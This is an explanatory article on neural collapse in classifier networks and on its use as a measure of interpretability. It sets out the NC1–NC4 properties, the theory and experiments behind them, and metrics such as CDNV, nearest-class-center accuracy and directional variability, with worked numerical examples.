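# Neural collapse as a measure of interpretability

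## What neural collapse is and how it came to be used as a measure of interpretability

Neural collapse is a geometric pattern that appears in neural networks trained to sort inputs into classes. Late in training, the network's internal representations of the examples in each class converge toward a single point, and the points for different classes end up equally spaced and as far apart as possible. *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) documented the pattern in image classifiers and named it. Some researchers have since used neural collapse to measure how interpretable a network's internal representations are. They pick categories that people have words for, such as "turning left" or "high speed", and measure how much the representations collapse toward those categories.

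### Hidden states, class means and spread

A network that sorts photographs into C classes consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first layer receives the pixels of a photograph x. The last inner layer produces a list of p numbers, where p is typically a few hundred or a few thousand. This list is the network's hidden state for the photograph, written $h(x)$. Researchers also call it a representation, a feature vector or an activation. The p numbers can serve as coordinates, so each photograph corresponds to a point in p-dimensional space.

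The final layer is a linear classifier. It has a weight vector $w_c$ and a number $b_c$ for each class, computes the score $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$, and outputs the class with the highest score. Because this layer can only divide the space with flat boundaries, the earlier layers have to place the points so that flat boundaries can separate the classes. Neural collapse describes where the points end up.

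The class mean $\mu_c$ is the average hidden state of all training examples in class c. The global mean $\mu_G$ is the average over all training examples. Within-class spread is the distance of examples from their own class mean, and between-class spread is the distance of the class means from the global mean. Suppose each hidden state is one number. Two cat photographs have hidden states 1 and 3, and two dog photographs have hidden states −1 and −3. The class means are 2 and −2, and the global mean is 0. Each hidden state is 1 away from its class mean, so the within-class variance is 1. Both class means are 2 away from the global mean, so the between-class variance is 4. The variance of all four numbers is 5, the sum of the two.

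With p numbers instead of one, the variances become covariance matrices, and for classes of equal size the same sum holds:

$$\Sigma_W = \mathrm{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \mathrm{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_T = \Sigma_W + \Sigma_B.$$

Here $h_{i,c}$ is the hidden state of the i-th example in class c. Neural collapse in one dimension would occur if further training moved both cats to 2 and both dogs to −2. The within-class variance would then drop to zero, and all the remaining variation would be between the classes.

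### The four properties

Papyan and colleagues found four changes that go together as training continues, and the literature refers to them as NC1 to NC4.

- NC1, variability collapse: the hidden states of the training examples converge to their class means, so that the spread within each class becomes negligible.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: seen from the global mean, the class means come to have equal length, every pair of them forms the same angle, and that angle is the widest one possible for C vectors.
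- NC3, self-duality: the weight vectors of the final layer line up with the centred class means, apart from a common scale factor.
- NC4, nearest class center: the final layer comes to output whichever class has its mean closest to the hidden state.

Let $\tilde\mu_c$ be the centred class mean $\mu_c-\mu_G$ scaled to length 1, let $M$ be the matrix whose columns are $\mu_c-\mu_G$, and let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors $w_c$. The arrows stand for convergence as training proceeds.

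$$\text{NC1:}\quad \Sigma_W \to 0$$

$$\text{NC2:}\quad \big|\,\|\mu_c-\mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\|\,\big| \to 0, \qquad \langle \tilde\mu_c, \tilde\mu_{c'}\rangle \to -\frac{1}{C-1} \quad (c \neq c')$$

$$\text{NC3:}\quad \left\| \frac{W^\top}{\|W\|_F} - \frac{M}{\|M\|_F} \right\|_F \to 0$$

$$\text{NC4:}\quad \arg\max_{c}\; \langle w_{c}, h\rangle + b_{c} \;\to\; \arg\min_{c}\; \|h-\mu_{c}\|$$

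($\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.) Taken literally, the formula for NC1 is too easy to satisfy. Dividing every hidden state by a thousand brings $\Sigma_W$ close to zero without changing the examples' relative positions. Researchers therefore always compare the spread within classes with the spread between them.

The arrangement in NC2 is a simplex equiangular tight frame (simplex ETF). The C vectors $\tilde\mu_c$ have length 1, and they sum to zero when the classes are of equal size and the means are of equal length. The squared length of their sum is C (the product of each vector with itself) plus C(C−1) times the common cosine (the product of each vector with every other one). Setting this to zero gives a cosine of −1/(C−1). This is the widest possible common angle, because a smaller cosine would make the squared length of the sum negative.

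With 2 classes the cosine is −1, so the two means point in opposite directions. With 4 classes it is −1/3, which gives 109.5 degrees, the angle between the corners of a regular tetrahedron seen from its centre. With 10 classes it is −1/9, or 96.4 degrees, and with 1,000 classes, as in the image dataset ImageNet, the angle is just above 90 degrees. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so when there are many classes, the angles alone are weak evidence of collapse.

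### Why training leads there

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, which is high when the network assigns little probability to the correct class. Unlike a count of errors, cross-entropy keeps falling after every training example is classified correctly, as the score of the correct class pulls further ahead of the others. Weight decay, a standard method for keeping weights small, prevents the network from gaining that lead merely by scaling everything up. Under this limit, the loss is lowest when examples within a class do not vary and the class means point as far apart as possible.

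Papyan and colleagues proved an idealised version of this. They assumed that a hidden state is its class mean plus a little Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and that no class mean is longer than 1. Among all choices of class means and linear classifier, the probability of error vanishes fastest as the noise goes to zero when the means form a simplex ETF, which is the only optimal arrangement up to rotation. The probability of error then shrinks roughly like $\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{C}{4(C-1)\sigma^2}\big)$. This is an old problem in communication theory, where the class means would be codewords sent over a noisy line.

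That proof assumes small within-class noise and does not model the network itself. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) included the network, studying two common modern designs, residual networks and transformers. They proved that the weights with the lowest possible regularized loss give approximately collapsed hidden states, and that the collapse gets closer to exact as the network gets deeper. Both theorems concern ideal solutions, and only experiments can show whether ordinary training reaches them.

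### The 2020 experiments and their limits

Papyan and colleagues trained three well-known architectures (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on each of seven standard image datasets: MNIST and SVHN (digits), FashionMNIST (clothing), and CIFAR10, CIFAR100, STL10 and ImageNet (objects and animals). They tried 10 learning rates for ImageNet and 25 for every other dataset, so they trained 30 models on ImageNet and 450 on the rest. For each pairing of dataset and architecture they kept the learning rate with the lowest final test error, so the published curves cover 21 of the 480 networks.

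They trained the networks for much longer than was needed to reach high accuracy on the training set, with 300 passes through the data for ImageNet and 350 for the other datasets. They used the term "terminal phase" for the part of training after the error on the training set reaches zero. In practice, they counted the phase as starting at 99.9% training accuracy (99.6% for ImageNet), because several of the datasets contain mislabelled images that can keep a network from reaching 100%. At intervals they paused training, passed the training images through the network, and computed the means and covariances of the last hidden layer.

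During training, the lengths of the class means became more equal, the cosines between them approached −1/(C−1), the weight vectors turned toward the class means, and the spread within classes fell relative to the spread between them. Much of this happened after the training error had reached zero. The share of test images for which the network predicted a different class from the one with the nearest mean also approached zero. Test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points during the terminal phase. It increased in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset and fell in three, two of them on ImageNet, where DenseNet dropped from 65.04% to 62.38%.

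The word "collapse" overstates what happened on the harder datasets. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* reports that in the 2020 measurements, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 10⁻⁴ on MNIST and above 1 on ImageNet.

The ImageNet runs used only 600 images per class, roughly half of those available, and the same paper (2026) notes that substantial spread within the classes remained even on this reduced set. The networks moved toward neural collapse but did not come close to completing it.

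Collapse also occurs mostly on the examples a network trained on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms it on training data in many realistic settings and reports that it does not occur on test data. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had argued that it carries over to new examples of the same classes. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the bound proved in the 2021 paper contains extra terms that shrink as the number of training examples per class grows. With finite data, the bound therefore allows new examples to cluster tightly around the class means without their spread reaching zero.

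Whether a network collapses also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns the loss into changes of the weights. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, ran about 3,900 trainings with six optimizers. Networks collapsed under plain stochastic gradient descent, which the 2020 experiments used, and under the popular optimizer Adam, but not under AdamW, a variant of Adam that shrinks the weights directly instead of adding the penalty to the gradient. The difference is one of degree, at least for NC1. In a run on FashionMNIST, the measure of within-class variability ended at 0.05 with gradient descent, 0.04 with Adam and 0.20 with AdamW, which was still 97% below its starting value. AdamW did more harm to the alignment between weights and class means, where the discrepancy ended at 0.78, against 0.29 with Adam. AdamW therefore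 still produces clusters, but without the full symmetric geometry.

### Two meanings of interpretability

The abstract of the 2020 paper lists "better interpretability" among the benefits of neural collapse, along with better generalization and robustness. Papyan and colleagues measured the other two but neither defined nor tested interpretability, so what they meant by it has to be inferred from the rest of the paper. They begin by complaining that researchers treat deep networks as black boxes, and they write that the symmetries "vastly simplify the behavior and analysis of trained classifiers". The simplification is NC4, which makes it possible to predict a collapsed classifier's output for a given hidden state by finding the nearest of the C class means, one per class.

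This rule follows from the other properties. By NC3 the weight vectors are proportional to the centred class means, and with the matching values of $b_c$ the highest score goes to the class with the largest inner product $\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\, h-\mu_G\rangle$. Now expand the squared distance from the hidden state to a class mean:

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h-\mu_G\|^2 - 2\,\langle \mu_c-\mu_G,\, h-\mu_G\rangle + \|\mu_c-\mu_G\|^2.$$

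The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last. The class with the largest inner product is therefore the one with the nearest mean. Papyan and his co-authors also proved that NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 if, for the given hidden states, the final layer either minimizes squared error or maximizes the margin between classes.

Interpretability in this sense concerns only the last step of the computation. It does not explain how the earlier layers map a photograph to its point in space. The four formulas also identify classes only by number, so a set of classes that no person would recognise could satisfy them as well as cats and dogs.

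In the later sense, a hidden state is interpretable to the extent that it groups examples by categories people can name, with examples a person would describe with the same word close together and examples with different descriptions apart. On this view, the class means are useful because each corresponds to a word. This view also extends the search beyond the last hidden layer, the only one measured in 2020. Parker, Onal and Stengel (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, had already found some degree of collapse in most inner layers of image classifiers, generally more in deeper layers. Within-class variance fell mostly in the early layers, while the angles between class means kept widening with depth.

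Taş and Wagner explicitly proposed to "measure neural collapse as a metric of interpretability" in *Words in Motion*, a paper first released in June 2024 and published at the ICLR conference in 2025. The paper concerns motion forecasting, the task of predicting where cars, cyclists and pedestrians will move next. They reasoned that a forecasting model's hidden states should contain features of motion that a person would recognise, so they sorted past movements into named categories of direction, speed and acceleration and tested how well the hidden states separate them. The model was never trained on these categories. They used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a category from the hidden states without altering them, and found high accuracy for several categories. This is a looser criterion than the four properties of neural collapse, because a probe can succeed whenever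 a flat boundary separates two groups, however widely each group is scattered. Taş and Wagner justify using probes by citing earlier evidence that probe accuracy and nearest-class-center accuracy agree. They also trained their models with AdamW, which is another reason to read their "collapse" as clustering by category and not as the complete simplex.

Neural collapse, which merges the examples within a class and keeps the classes apart, differs from two failures with similar names. In representation collapse, a network maps many distinct inputs to nearly the same point whatever their class, so the class structure disappears (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026, *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*). In model collapse, generative models get worse over successive generations as developers train them on more and more AI-generated data (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*).

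### Training labels and categories the network was never given

The 2020 paper covers only collapse toward training labels, the categories that the network learns to output. The loss rewards this kind of collapse, as the theorems above show, so finding it mostly confirms that training worked. For example, if the hidden states of a network trained to tell cats from dogs form a cat cluster and a dog cluster, this reveals little about what else the network computes. Collapse toward categories that the network was never given would be more informative, because the loss has no term for those categories.

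Galanti and colleagues trained classifiers on many classes and then looked at the hidden states for examples of new classes. These hidden states also clustered by class, so tightly that a few labelled examples were enough to train a good classifier on them. However, their theory assumes that the new classes come from the same source as the old ones. A network that has learned to separate hundreds of kinds of object can also separate some other kinds, but this is still close to what it was trained to do.

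In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning*, Ben-Shaul, Galanti and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained without labels. In self-supervised learning, the network receives altered copies of the same image, such as cropped or recoloured versions. Training pulls the hidden states of those copies together, while a second term in the loss keeps all images from landing on one point. The images came from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Assigning each hidden state to the nearest mean identified the original image almost perfectly and the class about 41% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. The hidden states had therefore collapsed around the individual images, as the loss rewarded, and partly around the classes that people had defined.

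Without training labels, it is not obvious which grouping to measure, so Ben-Shaul and colleagues ask which sets of classes the hidden states cluster toward. They point out that hidden states cannot collapse completely toward several different groupings at once. If all fast cars shared a single point, fast cars turning left and fast cars turning right would share it too, and the hidden states could not separate the two directions. A network that represents both speed and direction can therefore collapse only partially toward each. A low degree of collapse toward training labels suggests that training is unfinished or the task is hard, but for categories the network was never given, it may just mean that the hidden states also hold other information. The loss does not directly explain a high degree of collapse toward such a category. The category may be useful for the task, or it may already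 have been clear in the input.

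## Computing the measures

Researchers measure neural collapse with several formulas, all of which use hidden states from one layer of a trained network, each labeled with a category. Some formulas are much stricter than others, so the same hidden states can count as fully collapsed toward a category by one formula and hardly collapsed by another.

### From a trained network to class means

The procedure has five steps.

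1. Choose a layer and freeze the network, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Pass labelled examples through the network and record the hidden state of each example at that layer.
3. Group the hidden states by category, and compute the class means and the global mean.
4. Compute the spread within and between the categories, and from these the measures.
5. Repeat the calculation on held-out data and report that result.

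Papyan and colleagues applied the first four steps to the last hidden layer, using the training images and their labels. Other layers may need a rule for turning their output into a single list of numbers. A convolutional layer, for example, produces a grid of values for each filter, and Parker and colleagues flattened all the grids into one vector.

The global mean in step 3 can be defined as the average over all examples or as the average of the class means. The two are equal when the categories are the same size. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) compared a class-balanced convention with the alternative on trained classifiers, and the resulting measures differed by 0.5–0.6%. Human-defined categories can be far less equal in size. If 90% of cars drive straight on and 10% turn, the average over all examples is nine times closer to the mean of the first group than to the mean of the second,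 so the centred mean for turning is nine times as long, purely because of the counts. The average of the class means is equally far from both groups' means, whatever the counts.

Step 5 guards against two problems. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* reported that collapse on training data often does not carry over to new data. Class means and probes can also reflect chance patterns in the examples used to compute them.

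### Spread within categories

The standard measure of variability collapse combines the two covariance matrices. Kothapalli (2022), in *Neural Collapse*, a review of the field, gives it as

$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big).$$

The trace Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$. An ordinary inverse does not exist when the hidden states have more dimensions than there are categories, because C class means centred on their average span at most C−1 directions. The pseudoinverse inverts $\Sigma_B$ along those directions and is zero along all others. Let $u_k$ be the directions along which the class means vary (the eigenvectors of $\Sigma_B$) and $\lambda_k$ the between-class variance along each. The formula then becomes

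$$\text{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{k} \frac{u_k^\top \Sigma_W\, u_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

Each term in the sum is the within-class variance along one direction divided by the between-class variance along it. The sum is 0 at full collapse and has no upper limit. Within-class variance along a direction where the class means do not differ has no effect on the sum. A direction where they differ only slightly has a small $\lambda_k$, so its term can dominate.

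*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) points out that storing the covariance matrices takes too much memory in modern networks. If a convolutional layer produces 64 grids of 32×32 values, each hidden state has 65,536 numbers and each covariance matrix has 4.3 billion entries. In the second form of the formula, only the directions spanned by the centred class means matter, so one can project every hidden state onto them first and get the same result from matrices of at most C−1 rows and columns.

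A simpler version compares total variances. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) uses $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_B)$. Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, divide by the total instead and count a layer as collapsed when

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)} < 0.2,$$

that is, when less than a fifth of all the variance lies within classes. They chose the threshold from their own experiments and describe it as a weaker requirement than the original one, which is that NC1 approach zero.

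Galanti and colleagues introduced the class-distance normalized variance (CDNV), which compares categories two at a time. Let $\sigma_i^2$ be the average squared distance of the hidden states in category i from their class mean. Then

$$V_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}{2\,\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

Researchers usually report the average CDNV over all pairs of classes. A CDNV of 0 means full collapse. At a CDNV of 1, the typical distance of an example from its class mean is as large as the distance between the two class means, and at 0.01 it is a tenth as large. A single pair of classes with nearly identical means can raise the average far above the values for all other pairs, so it is safer to look at each pair as well.

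If categories have no relation to the hidden states, their true means coincide and their true CDNV is infinite. But means computed from $n$ examples per category differ by chance, with an expected squared distance of $2\sigma^2/n$. Dividing the measured variance, $\sigma^2(n-1)/n$, by this distance gives a CDNV of about $(n-1)/2$, or about 4.5 with 10 examples per category and 500 with 1,000. A CDNV of 4 is therefore evidence of some structure with 1,000 examples per category but not with 10.

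Papers name and define these measures differently. Taş and Wagner use the label NC1 for the CDNV, and some papers omit the 2 in its denominator, which doubles every value. Published values are therefore comparable only if their formulas match.

### Nearest class centers and linear probes

Two other measures are accuracies. Nearest class center (NCC) accuracy is the share of examples whose own class mean is the closest one. With N examples and $y_i$ as the category of example i, it is

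$$\text{NCC accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\big\{\, i : \arg\min_c \|h_i-\mu_c\| = y_i \,\big\}.$$

The best value is 100%, and guessing among C equally large categories gives 1/C.

Studies of training labels often report a slightly different quantity. Ben-Shaul and Dekel (2022), in *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers*, counted how often the nearest class mean disagrees with the network's own output. This "mismatch" corresponds to NC4. If the network was never trained to predict a category, such as "turning left", it has no output for the comparison, and only accuracy against the human label can be measured. NC3 can't be computed either, because the final layer has no weight vector for that category.

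A linear probe assigns a hidden state to the category with the highest score $\langle a_c, h\rangle + b_c$, where training sets the weights $a_c$ and the offsets $b_c$. Taş and Wagner trained their probes alongside the forecasting model, kept the probes' training signal from influencing the hidden states, and tracked accuracy on validation data, which is not used for training. The best value is again 100%.

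The nearest-class-center rule is a linear classifier. As in the derivation of NC4, the term $\|h\|^2$ in the squared distance is the same for every category, so the nearest mean is the one with the highest score $2\langle\mu_c,h\rangle - \|\mu_c\|^2$. This score has the form of a probe with $a_c = 2\mu_c$ and $b_c = -\|\mu_c\|^2$. NCC accuracy therefore cannot exceed that of the best linear classifier on the same examples.

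However, a trained probe may not be the best linear classifier. It learns by minimizing cross-entropy on a limited number of examples, and it can score slightly lower than NCC on new ones. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) reports test accuracies of 95.7% for NCC and 95.6% for a linear probe on a network trained with class labels on CIFAR10, when each used 100 labelled examples per class. In networks trained without labels, the probe scored higher.

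Both accuracies must be measured on held-out data. Each example pulls its own class mean slightly toward itself. When the hidden states have many more dimensions than there are examples per category, scoring the same examples that went into the means can therefore bring NCC accuracy close to 100%, even for categories assigned by coin toss. A linear probe can also fit arbitrary labels in this situation. On new examples with such labels, both accuracies fall to chance, but a probe's above-chance score is still hard to interpret without a baseline.

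### Angles between class means

NC2 has two parts, equal lengths and equal angles. For the lengths, Papyan and colleagues computed the standard deviation of $\|\mu_c-\mu_G\|$ across classes, divided by its average. For the angles, Parker and colleagues and *Neural Collapse Dynamics* compute the average gap between the cosines and their value in a simplex ETF:

$$\frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\left|\cos\big(\mu_c-\mu_G,\;\mu_{c'}-\mu_G\big)+\frac{1}{C-1}\right|.$$

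Both quantities are 0 for a perfect simplex.

Another option is the standard deviation of the pairwise cosines, which measures how unequal the angles are. In *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed it on the final layer's weight vectors, as a substitute for the class means, and used it to pick a varied set of snapshots from training. The standard deviation is 0 whenever all the angles are equal, even if they are narrow. This does not matter for centred class means of equal length, because these can have equal angles only if the cosine is −1/(C−1). But weight vectors can share a common component, so their cosines could all be 0.9 and the standard deviation would still be 0.

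These measures are of little use for many human-defined categories. If there are only two categories and the global mean is the average of their means, the centred means always have equal length and point in opposite directions. They therefore form a perfect simplex however badly the categories overlap. Categories with a natural order can be cleanly separate and still score badly. If a network encodes speed along a single direction, for example, the means for low, moderate and high speed lie on a line, so their angles are far from those of a simplex. Equal angles are more reasonable to expect for unordered categories, such as cats, dogs and lorries.

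### Ruling out representation collapse

The last measure is computed without categories, by dividing each hidden state by its own length, taking the standard deviation of each coordinate across all examples, and averaging these standard deviations over the coordinates. It is 0 if the network gives every input the same hidden state.

If the hidden states are spread evenly in all directions around zero, the result is $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 sum to 1, so on average each equals $1/d$. A coordinate with mean zero and mean square $1/d$ has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is also the highest possible result, because the coordinates' variances cannot sum to more than 1. For the 128-dimensional hidden states that Taş and Wagner studied, this maximum is 0.088.

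The test comes from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), which introduced SimSiam, a way of training image networks without labels. SimSiam trains a network to produce similar outputs for two altered copies of an image, and blocks the training signal through one of the two branches. With the block in place, the standard deviation stayed near $1/\sqrt{d}$ and the network reached 67.7% accuracy. Without it, the output quickly became constant and therefore useless.

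A value near $1/\sqrt{d}$ rules out representation collapse but gives no information about categories. Random hidden states reach it, and so can hidden states that have fully collapsed onto a few well-separated class means. A moderately low value is also ambiguous because it can result from a shared offset or from variation confined to a few coordinates.

### How the measures differ in strictness

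Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. Category A has examples at (1, 6) and (1, −4), and category B has examples at (−1, 4) and (−1, −6). A linear probe that uses only the sign of the first coordinate classifies all four examples correctly.

The class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The example at (1, −4) has a squared distance of 25 from its own mean but 4 + 9 = 13 from the mean of B, so the nearest-class-center rule assigns it to B. By symmetry, the rule assigns (−1, 4) to A. The other two examples are closer to their own means, so NCC accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing. Every example has a squared distance of 25 from its class mean, and the squared distance between the means is 4 + 4 = 8. The CDNV is therefore (25 + 25)/(2 × 8) = 3.125.

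The rule fails because it gives all directions equal weight when measuring distance. The large differences in the second coordinate, which do not distinguish the categories, outweigh the small differences in the first. A probe can give the second coordinate a weight of zero.

NCC accuracy can also be perfect without collapse. Suppose category A's examples move to (1, 10) and (1, −10), and category B's to (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). The class means are now (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each example's squared distance is 100 to its own mean and 104 to the other. NCC accuracy is therefore 100%, but the CDNV has risen to 100/4 = 25 because the examples lie far from their means. The table compares all the measures on both sets of points.

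| Measure | Best possible value | A: (1, 6), (1, −4); B: (−1, 4), (−1, −6) | A: (1, ±10); B: (−1, ±10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDNV | 0 | 3.125 | 25 |
| $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W)/\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_T)$ | 0 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$ | 0 | 3.125 | 0 |
| NCC accuracy | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Best linear classifier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Average angle gap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
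| Standard deviation of normalised hidden states | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The CDNV is the strictest measure of separation, followed by NCC accuracy and then probe accuracy. A low CDNV guarantees high NCC accuracy because few examples are then far from their category's mean. An example of category A can be closer to the mean of B only if its distance from its own mean is at least half the distance between the two means. High NCC accuracy guarantees that some linear classifier does at least as well. Neither guarantee holds in reverse, as the two sets of points show. High probe accuracy therefore shows that a category is linearly readable from the hidden states, but not that the examples cluster by that category.

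The standard measure, NC1, has no fixed place in this order. For the second set of points it is 0, the value for full collapse, even though the examples in each class are 20 apart. This is because the class means differ only in the first coordinate and all the within-class spread is in the second. Galanti and colleagues describe their CDNV as essentially the same as the 2020 definition. Their description is reasonable for classifiers late in training, where spread shrinks in every direction, but for other hidden states the two measures can give completely different results.

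### Spread along the line between two means

Only some of the spread within a category can cause errors. Whether a hidden state is closer to $\mu_i$ or to $\mu_j$ depends only on its position along the line through the two means, so spread at right angles to that line is harmless. Luthra, Yang and Galanti built a second measure on this fact. Let $u_{ij}$ be the vector of length 1 that points from one class mean to the other, and let $\Sigma_i$ be the covariance matrix of category i. The directional CDNV is

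$$\tilde V_{ij} = \frac{u_{ij}^\top\,\Sigma_i\,u_{ij}}{\|\mu_i-\mu_j\|^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of category i along the line.

In the worked example, the line runs diagonally, with $u = (1,1)/\sqrt2$. Each point differs from its class mean by (0, 5) or (0, −5), which is $\pm 5/\sqrt2$ along the line. The variance along the line is 12.5, so the directional CDNV is 12.5/8, or about 1.56. This is half the full CDNV because the spread lies at 45 degrees to the line. For the points at (±1, ±10), the directional CDNV is 0. With two classes of equal size, NC1 is exactly twice the average directional CDNV, which explains the NC1 values in the table.

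Luthra and his co-authors use both kinds of variability to bound the error of a classifier that has seen only m labelled examples of each category. For C categories and m of at least 10,

$$\text{probe error} \;\le\; \text{NCC error} \;\le\; (C-1)\left[\,14\,\mathrm{Avg}\,\tilde V + \frac{28.5}{m}\,\mathrm{Avg}\,V\right],$$

where the averages run over all pairs of categories. The directional term remains however many examples there are. The full CDNV matters mainly when examples are few, because wide spread in any direction makes the class means hard to estimate. Suppose that two categories have a full CDNV of 1 and a directional CDNV of 0.01. The bound gives an error of at most 43% with 100 examples per category and at most 17% with 1,000.

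The constants are loose, and the bound grows in proportion to the number of categories, which Luthra and his co-authors acknowledge as limits on its practical use. For the worked example it exceeds 100% and is therefore uninformative. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti (2026), in *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning*, reduced the leading constant from 14 to 4 and proved that no smaller one is possible without further assumptions about the distribution. If the class means are known exactly, an example is misclassified only if it lies more than half the distance between the means away from its own mean, in the direction of the other one. Cantelli's inequality, a standard limit on how often a variable can stray far to one side of its mean, gives

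$$\text{NCC error} \;\le\; \frac{4\tilde V}{1+4\tilde V}$$

for two categories. A directional CDNV of 0.01 then limits the error to about 4%, whatever the shape of the distribution. The extra terms for a finite number of examples depend on the full CDNV and shrink roughly in proportion to 1/m.

In high dimensions, the directional CDNV can be much smaller than the full CDNV. It cannot be larger for the same category, because the variance along one line is part of the total variance. If the spread is equal in all d directions, the directional CDNV is the full CDNV divided by d. With 128 dimensions and a full CDNV of 1, the directional CDNV would then be 0.008 and the NCC error at most 3%. A full CDNV near 1 can therefore occur with either poor or almost perfect separation.

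Training without labels reduces the directional CDNV more than the full CDNV. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti trained image networks with four self-supervised methods for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and measured collapse toward the object classes. The directional CDNV fell from 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.13, while the full CDNV fell only modestly. The 2025 experiments had shown the same pattern for one of these methods.

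The difference between the full and directional CDNV matters especially for categories that cut across each other, such as speed and direction. Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for fast cars and −1 for slow ones, and the second is 1 for right turns and −1 for left turns. The hidden states form four points at (±1, ±1). For speed, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the two turning directions produce a within-class variance of 1, so the full CDNV is 1/4. The directional CDNV is 0 for both categories. With nine independent yes-or-no categories stored the same way, the full CDNV for each would be 2, although every category could be read off without error. Hidden states cannot collapse completely toward several groupings at once, but the directional CDNV can still be small for all of them, though only if the categories use different directions. Luthra, Salunkhe and Galanti proved that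 when two categories are independent of each other, with classes of equal size, and both have a small directional CDNV, the lines between their class means are nearly perpendicular.

### Which layer to measure

The last hidden layer is the obvious place to measure collapse toward training labels, because the final classifier takes its input from it. It may be a poor choice for other categories. If a classifier has collapsed all photographs of cats onto one point in that layer, the activations there are the same for cats indoors and cats outdoors, even if those in an earlier layer differ. The studies of intermediate layers are therefore useful for choosing a layer, although almost all of them measured collapse toward training labels.

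In these studies, collapse builds up over several layers. Rangamani and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on four image datasets. In networks whose last layer collapsed, the within-class share of the variance dropped below their threshold at an earlier layer and stayed below it in later layers. The nearest-class-center rule at this earlier layer was already as accurate as the whole network. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) varied the number of layers and plotted the CDNV and NCC accuracy for each layer. Once a network exceeded a certain depth, NCC separation was nearly perfect in all of its top layers.

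The layer at which collapse begins depends on the difficulty of the task. Parker and colleagues compared the network's output with the nearest class mean at each layer. The disagreement reached zero in fairly shallow layers on the digit datasets MNIST and SVHN, but only in the final layers on CIFAR100, with its 100 classes. Ben-Shaul and Dekel found that disagreement decreased with depth on both training and test data, in image networks and in BERT, a language model they trained further to classify sentences. A layer that suits one category may therefore be too early for another in the same network.

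The choice of measure also affects which layer looks best. In the networks that Parker and colleagues studied, NC1 levelled off after the early layers, but the nearest-class-center rule kept improving in the later ones. Someone who looked only at NC1 might wrongly conclude that the later layers add nothing.

In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) measured the four properties across layers and across checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers of 4,096 units and averaged the results over ten runs per dataset. Once training was under way, NC1 decreased with depth, and it decreased at every layer as training continued. In the last hidden layer it fell from 1.25 to 0.004 on MNIST, from 2.85 to 0.002 on FashionMNIST, from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR100.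 Because the scale of NC1 depends so much on the dataset, as the starting values show, the value for an untrained network is a useful reference point.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto's results for CIFAR100 contrast with those of Parker and colleagues, who found no significant decrease in within-class variability on that dataset and described the measurements as noisy. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto modelled their networks on Parker and colleagues' networks, with the same width, depth and squared-error loss, so architecture alone does not explain the difference. The formula may contribute, because with 100 classes it divides by up to 99 between-class variances, and a few very small ones are enough to make the total unstable.

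NC1 measures the size of the variation within classes relative to the distances between classes, but not the form of that variation, which can still have structure when NC1 is very low. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto computed how the activities of the units in a layer correlate across the images of one class. They split each class into two random halves and found that the correlation patterns of the halves became less alike late in training, as NC1 approached zero. Part of the effect came from units that had stopped responding to entire classes, but a weaker effect remained after they corrected for these units.

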